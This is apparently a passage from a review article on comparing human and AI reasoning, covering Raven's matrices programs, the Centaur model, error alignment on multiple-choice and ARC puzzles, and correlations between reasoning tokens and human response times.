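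Problem 17 is more informative because it is ambiguous. The answer depends on whether the solver sees a reflection or a rotation.

| Answer to Problem 17 | People who chose it | Program's match score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.40 |

The program ranks the three answers in the same order as people do. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match theirs one time in six. The match is a good sign, but it comes from a single problem.

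The program's processing demands also correlated with the time people took, at 0.59 in its normal mode and 0.75 in a mode called Shape-Identicality. With only 20 problems, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.20 to 0.82 and 0.46 to 0.90. Reporting 0.75 alone is right only if the designers chose that mode before seeing the human times. Otherwise it is the better of two attempts, and a fair summary should include both correlations.

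### The same test, solved in other ways

Comparing programs that work differently can show how much matching people's results on Raven's matrices depends on how a program works. In 1990 Carpenter, Just and Shell published two programs for the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a harder version of the test. They had tracked people's eye movements and worked out five rules that covered nearly all the items. In one rule, an object changes steadily across a row; in another, each row contains the same three objects in a different order. Their program FAIRAVEN did about as well as the average student in their study. BETTERAVEN, which had an extra rule and could backtrack when a rule didn't work, did as well as the best students.

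Both programs used rules drawn from the test itself and image descriptions that the researchers wrote by hand, based on what participants had said. People had already done part of the work of deciding what to look at. Carpenter and colleagues defended the handwritten descriptions on the grounds that scores on Raven's matrices correlate highly with scores on nonvisual tests, which suggests that perception matters little. Lovett and colleagues explain the correlation differently. Both kinds of test may require skill at finding a useful description of a problem, in which case the programs left out something important.

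Later tests support the rules more than this criticism might suggest. Other researchers found that items with more rules, and more complex ones, are harder for people. Yang and Kunda describe how Embretson used Carpenter and colleagues' account to predict the difficulty of newly generated items. These results are good evidence that the rules capture what makes the items hard, but weaker evidence that people apply them as the programs do.

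*Visual-Imagery-Based Analogical Construction in Geometric Matrix Reasoning Task* (Yang, McGreggor and Kunda, 2022) describes ASTI+, a program that works directly on images of the test pages. It rotates, flips, adds or subtracts images and checks how well the results overlap with other images in the matrix. The basic measure of overlap is the number of black pixels two images share, divided by the number that are black in at least one of them. For example, if flipping the first image reproduces the second, the program flips the third and looks for an answer option that resembles the result. ASTI+ solved 57 of the 60 standard items.

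ASTI+ needs no handwritten descriptions, but its designers chose its transformations "based largely on inspections of the Raven's test". They also ran it with different sets of transformations and different ways of dividing up the matrix, and the total scores of these versions covered most of the range for people aged 6 to 19. By choosing among the versions, a designer could match the average score of almost any group.

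| Program | Input | Method | Score on the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME with CogSketch, 2017 | Redrawn shapes | Lines up relations | 56 of 60 |
| ASTI+, best version | Scanned pages | Transforms and overlays pixels | 57 of 60 |
| Fractal model | Scanned images | Compares many small parts of images | 50 of 60 |
| BETTERAVEN | Handwritten descriptions | Applies known rules | Not run; estimated at 59 of 60 |

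The first two programs have almost the same total score but use very different methods, so the items each one fails are more informative than the totals. According to Lovett and Forbus, the predecessor of ASTI+ failed on items in which each row contains the same three objects in a different order, though people find these fairly easy. The fractal model reached the 75th percentile on the advanced test but only the 41st on the easier standard one. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one group of transformations did well on sets D and E but poorly on A, B and C, which are easier for people.

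So a program doesn't automatically find the same items hard as people do. But designers can add a transformation to fix a program's failure on an item people find easy, and a program that solves nearly everything has few failures to compare with people's. It would be useful to check whether the three items that the best version of ASTI+ failed are among the six hardest for people. If they are, failing those items is no reason to prefer structure mapping to overlaying pixels.

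Researchers have given other reasons to prefer one of the two. Lovett and Forbus argue that searching exhaustively through pixels doesn't fit what psychologists know about human perception. Yang and Kunda cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people often use mental images to solve these items. People may well do both, and a list of solved and unsolved items can't show how much they do of each.

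### Why building in a theory can be legitimate

A designer who wants to test a theory has to build it into the program, so some tailoring is unavoidable. The advantage of a program like SME is that its mechanism is explicit, so a researcher can trace why it fails an item and work out which other items it should fail. Lovett and colleagues trace two of the program's four failures in their 2010 study to its limited descriptions of objects and groups. They suggest that people find those items hard because solving them requires noticing more advanced features. BETTERAVEN's approach might solve more items, but it couldn't provide this explanation because people wrote its descriptions.

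Lovett and colleagues conclude that the program's failures "predict and explain human performance". "Predict" is too strong, because the figures on human difficulty dated from 1993. But the explanation can be used to predict that new items requiring the same features will be hard for people, and that items of similar length that don't require them will be easier.

The designers have also reduced the tailoring. Gentner and Forbus (2025) report that researchers used to write most of SME's inputs by hand, but other systems have supplied most of them for the past two decades. Lovett (2012) used identical representations in programs for Raven's matrices, geometric analogies and an odd-one-out task with images. *Spatial Routines for Sketches* (2019) presents automatic descriptions as a way to avoid inputs "overly tailored to the model by the experimenters". Tomai, Lovett and colleagues had already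 argued in *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems* that most of the computations in an earlier program were general-purpose.

The designers used the same descriptions for several tasks, which is good evidence that they did not write the descriptions to suit particular Raven's items. They also checked one important setting, how similar two rows must be before the program accepts a strategy. They had set it at 0.80, and any value from 0.67 to 0.87 gave the same results.

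The program is still partly tailored to the test. In both versions, people divided the drawings into separate objects before the program processed them. The 2017 version includes an operation for continuing a repeated texture, which it needed for four items. It also assumes that certain complex comparisons never involve a change of shape. Lovett and Forbus say this assumption holds for the standard test but may not hold for future tests.

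### Training on human choices

Neural networks trained on large sets of matrices such as RAVEN are tailored to the items. Centaur, a language model trained on the choices of more than 60,000 participants (Binz et al., *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025), is tailored to the people as well. Such a model learns to reproduce people's mistakes along with their correct answers. If 30 percent of people solve an item, the best prediction of a random person's answer gives the correct option a 30 percent chance. Because the model is trained to match people in this way, a similar difficulty profile is not independent evidence of a shared mechanism.

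Binz and colleagues tested Centaur in several ways, some of which rule out more tailoring than others. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did, so it had not simply memorized individuals. But the training data included other people who had done the same experiments, and one group's average choices can predict another's. On the math test described earlier, two samples of students had very similar difficulty profiles, so a table of success rates from one would have matched the other closely.

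Centaur also made good predictions when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and in new domains. A table of past answers couldn't do this, so Centaur must have learned something more general. That could be a set of regularities in people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat choices that were rewarded. A model can learn such a regularity without following the steps that produce it in people.

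Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur's internal representations became more similar to human brain activity after training. This is evidence about the model's internal workings rather than its answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that today's neural networks differ from brains in fundamental ways. This doesn't refute the measured similarity, but similar activity can arise without a shared mechanism, just as similar answers can.

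*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a unified model of behavior rather than of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. It adds that the same approach could model any behavioral data, including data that no person produced. If so, we learn little about what is distinctive in human thinking from a good fit to people. This criticism is weaker against successful predictions in new domains than against results on familiar experiments, because a method that could fit anything after training might still have predicted the new domains wrongly.

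The case for Centaur partly depends on the original paper's modest claim that predicting behavior in many settings is a first step toward a unified theory. On this view, the explanation can come later. The critics doubt that this step leads to such a theory at all. When the paper came out, before these criticisms, Binz said that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community", according to Whalen in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, and the team made the model freely available for this purpose. Whalen also notes that most of the training data came from educated people in industrialized Western countries, so even a good match may not extend to other populations.

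### How to test for tailoring

The most direct test is to run the finished program on items its designers have never seen. Such items already exist for Raven's matrices. Yang and Kunda describe a parallel version of the standard test, published in 1998, whose items were meant to match the originals one by one in difficulty. If a program has learned only the quirks of the old items, it should also fail parallel items whose originals it solved. A third version, Standard Progressive Matrices Plus, replaces moderately difficult items with harder ones, which would make it useful for testing programs that fail only three or four items on the original.

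Researchers can also generate items by computer. One program produced 840 matrices that college students found about as hard as those in the standard test. Another, IMak, is free and open source, so anyone can use it to produce new items. But researchers need to test generated items on people first, because the items can be far too hard. On 18 items from a large set made for training AI, people without prior experience failed almost all of them, while experienced people got more than 80 percent right.

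Before the new test begins, the designers should freeze the program, including its rules, thresholds and choice of mode, and publish a list of the items they expect it to fail. If people have to prepare the drawings, someone who doesn't know the predictions should do it. If the designers repair the program after the results come in, they need to test the new version on another set of unseen items.

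A program that solves new items of the same kind may still be tailored to that kind, so the next step is a different test. Lovett and Forbus explain that many items on the advanced matrices require a search for features that aren't obvious, which their 2017 program can't do. It should therefore fail those items and solve most of the others. If people also find the items it fails harder than equally long items it solves, that would support Lovett and Forbus's account of difficulty much more than another high score on the standard test would.

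Researchers should run a rival program with a different mechanism on the same tests, under the same restrictions. Suppose a structure-mapping program and an imagery program get the same results on 48 of 60 new items, and each fails six of the remaining 12 that the other solves. Only those 12 items can favor one program over the other. If people find the six that only the structure-mapping program failed much harder than the other six, the evidence favors structure mapping. If people find both sets equally hard, the match with people may reflect complexity that affects both programs.

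When testing a model trained on human answers, researchers should withhold whole experiments from training as well as individual participants. They should compare the model with the language model it was trained from and, where the items are familiar, with a table of average human choices. They could also train a second copy of the original language model on choices generated by a simple artificial rule that no person follows. If this copy predicts the artificial choices in new tasks as well as the first model predicts human ones, the first model's success shows how flexible the training method is and gives little reason to think the model works like a person.

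## Comparing wrong answers

A difficulty profile records that a solver missed an item, but not which wrong answer it gave. Two solvers can miss the same item for different reasons, and their wrong answers may show this. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3, with 5/6, 2/5 and 1/5 among the options. Students who choose 2/5 have probably added the numerators and the denominators separately. The choice of 1/5 is harder to explain. If a person chooses 2/5 and a model chooses 1/5, kappa calculated from right/wrong scores still counts this as agreement, because both answers are wrong.

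### Measuring agreement on errors

To compare errors, a researcher records every wrong answer, keeps the items that both people and the model sometimes miss, and compares how each group's errors divide among the wrong options. For example, if people and a model each answer a four-option item many times and the right answer is A, the researcher compares how each group's errors divide among B, C and D.

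| Option | Humans | Model | Share of human errors | Share of model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 40% | 40% | – | – |
| B | 36% | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| C | 18% | 18% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 6% | 36% | 10% | 60% |

People and the model both fail 60 percent of the time, so the item is equally hard for them. But a randomly chosen human error matches a randomly chosen model error only 21 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6). Errors from two people match 46 percent of the time, which is the human ceiling for this item. The model's errors match people's even less often than random guesses among B, C and D would, since those would match 33 percent of the time.

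Equal guessing is often too low a baseline, though. If D is absurd, such as a negative length, a solver could rule it out and guess between B and C. It would then match human errors 45 percent of the time, almost the human ceiling, without sharing any misconception. Researchers can estimate this baseline by collecting answers from people or models that see only the options.

*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure for whole tests called *misclassification agreement*. It is kappa calculated only on the items that both solvers missed, with agreement meaning that they gave the same wrong answer. The chance correction uses how often each solver gives each answer. This works for naming pictures, where "cat" means the same thing every time. In a multiple-choice test, option B means something different in each item, so the correction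 removes little more than the agreement caused by a shared preference for certain letters.

Comparing only the items that both test-takers missed also leaves few items. If people miss 40 percent of items, a model misses 10 percent and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only four items in 100. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model both missed 15 items and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 67 percent. Shuffling the answers gave an expected rate of 31 percent, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 15 items, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 38 to 88 percent.

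The human ceiling, which is how much people agree with each other, can differ greatly between which items people get wrong and which wrong answers they give. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analyzed how people and models named objects in distorted photographs. When the photographs had very low contrast, people tended to fail on the same photographs but seldom gave the same wrong name. A model that seldom gave the same wrong names as people on these photographs would therefore be no less humanlike than another person.

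### Students' misconceptions

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared students with models from the Llama and Qwen families on 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49 to 59 percent of the time. Picking one of the three wrong options at random would match the students' choice 33 percent of the time.

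Students who answer incorrectly don't always choose the most common wrong option either. In the paper's example, 30 percent of students choose B, 20 percent C and 15 percent D, so only 46 percent of the students who answer incorrectly choose B. Liu and colleagues also score each model error by dividing the share of students who chose that option by the share who chose the most common wrong one. The models averaged 0.73 to 0.80. Picking at random among the three wrong options in the example would average 0.72, so this score needs its own guessing baseline.

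The agreement also depended on how the model answered. When the largest Qwen model saw all the options and picked a letter, 59 percent of its errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. The figure fell to 43 percent when the researchers scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the others. Some of the agreement may therefore come from comparing the options. But the model missed 435 questions with the first method and 1,323 with the second, so the two percentages describe different sets of questions.

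A newer study, *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026), found less resemblance on 21 physics questions that were not yet online, so the models could not have seen them in training. It compared 267 first-year students with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models, with each model answering every question 30 times. On six questions, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option in at least 40 percent of its runs, and that option was never the students' most common error. GPT-5.2's clearest errors therefore show no sign of students' misconceptions, but this does not show that it avoids them, because random errors would also produce no matches on six questions at least about 10 percent of the time.

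Tufino and colleagues also found that each model's errors clustered on one option, while the students' errors were more spread out. The contrast is weak because it compares repeated runs of one model with many different people.

### Copying part of the puzzle

Multiple-choice tests limit which mistakes a solver can make. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), unrelated to the school science test also called ARC, has no answer options. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids and what each one turns into, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colors in a billion ways, so two solvers are unlikely to give the same wrong answer unless something in the puzzle suggests it.

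Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of people and language models, using 16 simplified puzzles, in *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* Visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 3 to 76, attempted the puzzles on tablets, while the models received the grids as rows of numbers. On the eight easier puzzles, the models averaged 33 percent correct, between children aged 3 to 5 (17 percent) and those aged 6 to 8 (50 percent).

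Two raters then sorted the wrong answers without knowing which came from people. Copying all or part of a grid from the puzzle was the most common error among children under 9 and was also common among the models. Copying quickly became rarer in older children. Opiełka and colleagues describe it as a fallback that models share with young children.

People's and models' other errors were less alike. People often had the right idea but made a slip, such as using the wrong color, while models rarely did. Models more often merged the grids cell by cell or did arithmetic on the color codes. One model subtracted teal (4) from purple (6) and got orange (2).

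Two puzzles, like Problem 17 of the geometric analogies, had more than one valid answer, and the choice between them was informative. They could be solved either by noticing what was inside or outside a shape or by deleting rows or columns. People took the first approach in 115 of 141 cases, and models took it in one of seven. The sample of seven is small, but a result this lopsided would be unlikely if the models had the same preference as people.

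Copying is weak evidence that models reason like children, because any solver that has found no rule might copy something. The best models in the study, which came from OpenAI, rarely copied. The arithmetic errors may result from showing the models numbers, so they are not clear evidence of a different kind of reasoning. Opiełka and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Vision made many such errors even though it also saw a picture of each puzzle. However, it still received the numbers, which could have caused the errors.

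### Writing errors as short programs

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong grid. Their method has four steps:

1. They start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. They give a language model the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and ask it to edit a few lines so that the program produces that answer. It makes 15 attempts, changing at most two, four or eight lines.
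3. They run each edited program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. On grids of ten or more cells, they allow up to two cells to differ.
4. They compare the programs they kept with the correct one.

In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the others blue. People often give the same wrong answer as a program that colors the rightmost shape red instead. The program's rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

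More than 1,700 people attempted 800 puzzles. Two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, attempted 400 of those puzzles ten times each. GPT-OSS did so at three levels of reasoning effort. The researchers removed near misses, blank grids and copies, then found programs for 49 percent of the remaining human errors and 52 to 63 percent of the models' errors.

The comparison excluded copies of the test grid, the fallback that Opiełka and colleagues had described. These copies made up 11.6 percent of GPT-OSS's wrong grids at low effort, 5.5 percent at medium and 1.6 percent at high, compared with 8.6 percent of people's wrong grids on the same 400 puzzles. Copying therefore seems to depend at least partly on how much reasoning the model does.

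To compare people and models fairly, LeGris and colleagues focused on the 56 puzzles for which they had errors from people and from both models at every effort level. They also trained classifiers to distinguish human errors from machine errors based on which operations the edits had added or removed. The last column of the table gives the chance that a classifier correctly identifies the machine error when given one human error and one machine error from the same puzzle. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

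| Model and effort | Accuracy, 400 puzzles | Extra shortening | Wrong feature | Machine error identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12 points | 64% | 58–61% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 19 points | 62% | 57–63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 23 points | 49% | 68–69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 29 points | 43% | 74–77% |

"Extra shortening" measures how much simpler the mistaken rules are. The editing method tends to shorten programs anyway, so the researchers subtracted the shortening it produced on correct answers. For people, the extra shortening across all 400 puzzles was 14 percentage points. "Wrong feature" is the share of errors in which the solver applied the right operation but based it on the wrong property, as with the rightmost shape. This was also the most common human error, at 45 percent.

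LeGris and colleagues infer that people and models both settle for rules that are good enough. The results for GPT-OSS support this, because the same model produced simpler rules when it reasoned less. But almost any solver that fails to find a complicated rule might end up with a simpler one. The method also can't add lines to a program, so it tends to miss errors that make the rule more complicated. About half of the human errors have no program, and people and models could differ more on those.

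When a person's mistaken rule fitted only some of the examples, it fitted the first ones 41 percent of the time and the last ones 17 percent. Among the models, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed a similar pattern, at 36 and 22 percent. People may stop checking a rule once it has worked a few times, but the pattern could also arise because puzzle designers put the simplest examples first.

The study doesn't use one group's wrong answers to predict the other's. The classifiers show only how easy the errors are to tell apart, and for the two strongest configurations they did little better than chance. The errors might be similar, but the researchers also had far fewer errors from these configurations to train the classifiers on. They also used different models to edit the programs for these puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro for the human errors and Gemini 3.5 Flash for the machine errors, so the classifiers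 could have picked up on differences between the two editors. Those differences probably aren't the main explanation for the high figures at low effort, because they should have helped with the stronger configurations too.

People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. Across all 400, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.34, while the model configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The errors on the 56 shared puzzles may therefore be broadly similar in form even though people and models differ in which puzzles they find difficult. Counting how often people and models produced the same wrong grid would test more directly whether they make the same mistakes.

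### Other causes of shared and differing errors

Two solvers may make the same mistake because of the item itself. Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest that some distorted photographs contain "false leads" that make one object look like a particular other object to both people and models. A faulty answer key can also produce shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, all four models missed six of the 46 items, and on one of these they all chose D where the key listed B. Researchers should check the key and wording of such items before treating the errors as misconceptions.

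Models may also learn mistakes from human writing. A model that has read many wrong solutions might repeat 2/5 as the answer to 1/2 + 1/3, or it might have learned to add the numerators and add the denominators. Only the second would resemble the student's method. A problem with unusual numbers can help distinguish them. For 7/23 + 4/19, the mistaken rule gives 11/42, an answer the model is unlikely to have read.

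A model may make different errors from humans because of how it reads the item. One of the physics questions shows a drone flying straight across a river as a boat passes. GPT-5.2 misread the direction of flight in all 30 runs, then applied the correct physics to the wrong direction. About 85 percent of students answered correctly. On another question, GPT-5.2 failed 97 percent of the time when the English translation used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. When the translation used "attached" instead, it was right 80 percent of the time.

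Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tested this explanation on grid puzzles. GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 8 percent of the puzzles in a smaller version of ARC when it worked directly from images. When it first described each image in words, without seeing the others, it solved 20 percent. The researchers also read its reasoning on 50 puzzles and traced 39 of its 44 errors to misreading a grid.

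This probably overstates the role of misreading, because they assigned each error to the first step that went wrong. With the descriptions, misreadings fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so more than half of the improvement in reading just led to a different error. Wang and colleagues note that people also find these puzzles much harder as rows of numbers. Researchers could give people the numerical version and see whether their errors become more like those of a model that reads the same numbers.

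## Comparing time and effort

When a model solves every item, researchers can still compare how much work each item takes. For people, the usual measure is *response time*, the time between seeing an item and answering it. An adult may get both 3 + 4 and 38 + 47 right every time but take longer on the second sum. For a reasoning model, the usual measure is the number of *reasoning tokens*, the tokens it generates before its final answer.

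Comparing effort matters most on easy problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the results of six reasoning models and left out 168 arithmetic problems because all the models scored at ceiling on them. The length of the models' reasoning might still show which of those problems are harder for them.

### What seconds and tokens leave out

Response time includes perception, reading, attention and the movement needed to respond, as well as deliberation (Davidson, 2025, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*). Arthur controlled for item length to remove differences in reading time. Some people also rush through online studies while others take their time, so researchers average over many people or adjust for each person's usual speed.

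People can also trade speed for accuracy. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* describes *drift-diffusion models*, which treat a decision as a partly random walk toward one of two answers as evidence comes in. Suppose each piece of evidence favors the right answer 60 percent of the time, and a person responds once one answer is two pieces ahead. She will be right 69 percent of the time, after an average of about four pieces. If she waits until one answer is four pieces ahead, she will be right 84 percent of the time, after an average of about 13. Her response time more than triples even though the item is no harder, so response times need to be read together with accuracy.

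Researchers count a model's tokens instead of timing it because processing time depends more on the computer hardware than on the model's effort, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. But a token count misses any work the network does without writing it down, and it includes repetition that doesn't help solve the problem. The written reasoning may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer, since it often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

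Seconds and tokens can't be compared directly, so researchers usually take the logarithm of both and correlate them. A high correlation means only that items that take people longer also tend to take the model more tokens.

### Seven tasks

In the best-known comparison, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven tasks. They found similar patterns in other open models. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025. The item counts below come from two later papers that reused the tasks. The counts for the ARC puzzles come from Wang's paper, and those for the other tasks come from Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026).

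| Task | What the solver does | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Calculates | 84 |
| Arithmetic in words | Calculates | 84 |
| Syllogisms | Solves short deductive problems | 32 |
| Formal logic | Judges whether statements are consistent | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | Combines relations, such as A above B and B above C | 84 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges causes in short stories | 144 |
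| ARC | Finds the rule behind colored grids and applies it | 400 |

Within each task, DeepSeek-R1 tended to use more tokens on the problems that took people longer. These correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according to Davidson, and averaged 0.57, according to Hu and Wang. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in response time. When de Varda and colleagues compared the average for each task, the correlation was 0.97. Both people and the model spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on ARC.

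The 0.97 correlation across tasks is more striking than the correlations within tasks, but it is weaker evidence because it doesn't compare problems of the same kind. The tasks differ so much that many measures could put them in roughly the right order. For example, almost any measure of work would put a simple sum below an ARC puzzle. The correlation is also based on only seven averages, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to nearly 1.

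DeepSeek-R1 wasn't trained on human response times, so its match with them is more independent than Centaur's. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News that the convergence is striking because developers don't care whether their models work as people do. Still, very different systems can produce correlations this large, as CogSketch did on geometric analogies.

### What the critics dispute

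PNAS published three critical letters in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each, in an exchange summarized by Hu and Wang. Marin Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, just as a bird and a car both take longer to cover a greater distance. Yueqing Hu, who co-wrote the summary, argued that a model's written reasoning may help it produce the text that follows without faithfully representing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match they described between human and model effort needs an explanation whether or not the algorithms are the same, and that the length of the written reasoning can predict human response times even if the reasoning isn't faithful.

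The third letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026), reported new experiments that varied how much the open model GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of the tasks. One condition removed the reasoning altogether. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. On a set of 12 sums, people took longer to add two-digit numbers than one-digit numbers, but the model used a similar number of tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues concluded that the correlation with human response times does not reflect similar reasoning.

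The result without reasoning shows that the model could solve most of these problems without writing anything down, but not that the length of its reasoning is unrelated to difficulty. A student who can add in her head might still write more lines of working for a longer sum. The original paper also claims that the match challenges the view that humanlike thinking requires symbols. Vankov and colleagues have a good answer to this claim. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models process symbols internally, so even a perfect match wouldn't settle whether humanlike thinking requires symbols.

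### Changing the reasoning budget

Hu and Wang tested whether the match between token counts and human response times changes when a model reasons more or less. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on every task except ARC, at low, medium and high effort settings. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one. The correlation across the six task averages was 0.89 at every setting. Hu and Wang conclude that the match is a stable result of training.

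The effort settings, however, barely changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was almost the same at low and high effort. Hu and Wang warn in their methods section that an unchanged match would be uninformative in that case, because the manipulation would have failed. They later treat the failure as a finding, proposing that the setting only limits how much a model may write and that training determines how it distributes its effort. That may be true, but the experiment can't show that the match withstands a change in effort, because the amount the models wrote hardly changed.

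The statistics are also inconclusive. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if the effort setting made no difference to the match as if it made one, which is below the usual threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence. ARC would have been a better test, because LeGris and colleagues found that the effort setting made a large difference to GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on it.

Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways: addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that need it, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. Testing two models on each comparison, with sums in digits and in words, gave 16 comparisons at each effort setting. The models used more tokens on the harder sums in all 16 at low and medium effort, and in 15 at high effort. Token counts were nearly the same at all three settings,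 so these are closer to 16 tests than to 48, but results this consistent are still unlikely to be chance.

The exception was the smaller model's comparison of one-digit and two-digit sums in words, the kind of contrast for which Vankov and colleagues had found little difference. These models seem to use few additional tokens for extra digits. An extra number to add had a large effect on both people and models.

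Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. It also had a significant effect on the larger model's token counts for sums in digits. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing long answers couldn't explain such a specific pattern. However, an effect can be significant in one format and not in the other even if the two effects don't differ reliably, so researchers should test that difference directly. Carrying also adds steps to write out, whether a person or a model does the calculation.

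### Learning to write longer answers

Vankov and colleagues suggest another explanation for the match. Reasoning models learn from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, so the models may simply reproduce that pattern.

Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions did not match people as well as their teachers did in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models. The teachers' token counts correlated with human effort at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.34 for the students. The students also matched people less well than they had before this training. Differences in size between teachers and students can't explain that drop, because the comparison is between each student and its own earlier version.

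In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) studied imitation in a simpler setting. They trained models from scratch to write out the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, takes to solve a maze. The number of steps A* needs measures exactly how hard the maze is. On mazes unlike those in the training data, the length of the models' reasoning matched this measure only loosely. The models often wrote very long solutions even for grids without walls.

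Both results suggest that a model can learn to write long solutions without learning when a problem needs one. But DeepSeek-R1 and many other reasoning models also learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which they try their own solutions and receive rewards for correct answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the match with people to this step, and even call humanlike cognition a product of it. Their correlations support only the narrower claim that models trained this way distribute their tokens more like people distribute their time. The maze models had no such training, so their failure is little evidence of whether DeepSeek-R1's match would hold on unfamiliar problems.

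### Making a decision harder on purpose

In most of these studies, researchers infer an item's difficulty from how long people take. Davidson instead deliberately made some decisions harder. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. The posts differed in the slurs they contained and in less obvious ways, such as the topic, the replies and the number of likes. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

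The choice is easy if only one post contains a serious slur, but if both contain the same slur, a careful solver has to consider the rest of each post. Davidson therefore expected these pairs to take more effort. People took 31 percent longer over them, and the models used between 51 percent (Gemini) and 306 percent (Qwen 3.5 9B) more tokens. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning also mentioned replies and likes more often for these pairs.

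The correlation between a person's response time and a model's token count for the same pair was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson grouped the pairs by the combination of slurs they contained and averaged both measures within each group, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. It was still 0.72 to 0.88 without the combinations in which both posts had the same slur. There were 28 combinations and about 27,000 decisions, so each average covers nearly 1,000 decisions and contains little noise from individuals. Averaging also hides any disagreement about which pairs within a combination are hard.

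This is the best evidence that something about the problem drives both measures. The pairs were random, so the similarity of the slurs caused the extra effort. The posts were also similar in length, and the models could not have remembered the correct answers because there were none. Davidson acknowledges that models may have learned in training to write more about any close comparison.

Even so, the result doesn't require people and models to reason alike. A short program could compare the slurs first and look at the topic, replies and likes only if the slurs were equally offensive. It would also take more steps for matching pairs. Davidson doesn't claim that people and models share internal processes, and notes that different systems can distribute their effort similarly if each adapts to the task.

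### Invented words

The match between tokens and time disappears on some tasks. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two Italian experiments with *pseudowords*, which look like words but have no meaning. In the first, people saw a real word such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) and chose which of two pseudowords, "enfi" or "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they matched one pseudoword to one of two real words. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants.

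Chen and colleagues measured difficulty by people's response times and by how evenly they split between the two options. On an average item, about 71% chose one option and 29% the other. This measure was reliable: results from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second, after a correction for splitting the sample. The researchers also counted the reasoning tokens of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Token counts correlated positively with human difficulty for o4-mini, but showed no consistent relation overall.

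Noise in the models' answers may explain this, but noise in the human data can't. Each model did every experiment three times with each of two prompts, and o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16 to 32 percent of the items. For comparison, three coin tosses all land the same way 25 percent of the time. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with individual people significantly more often than chance.

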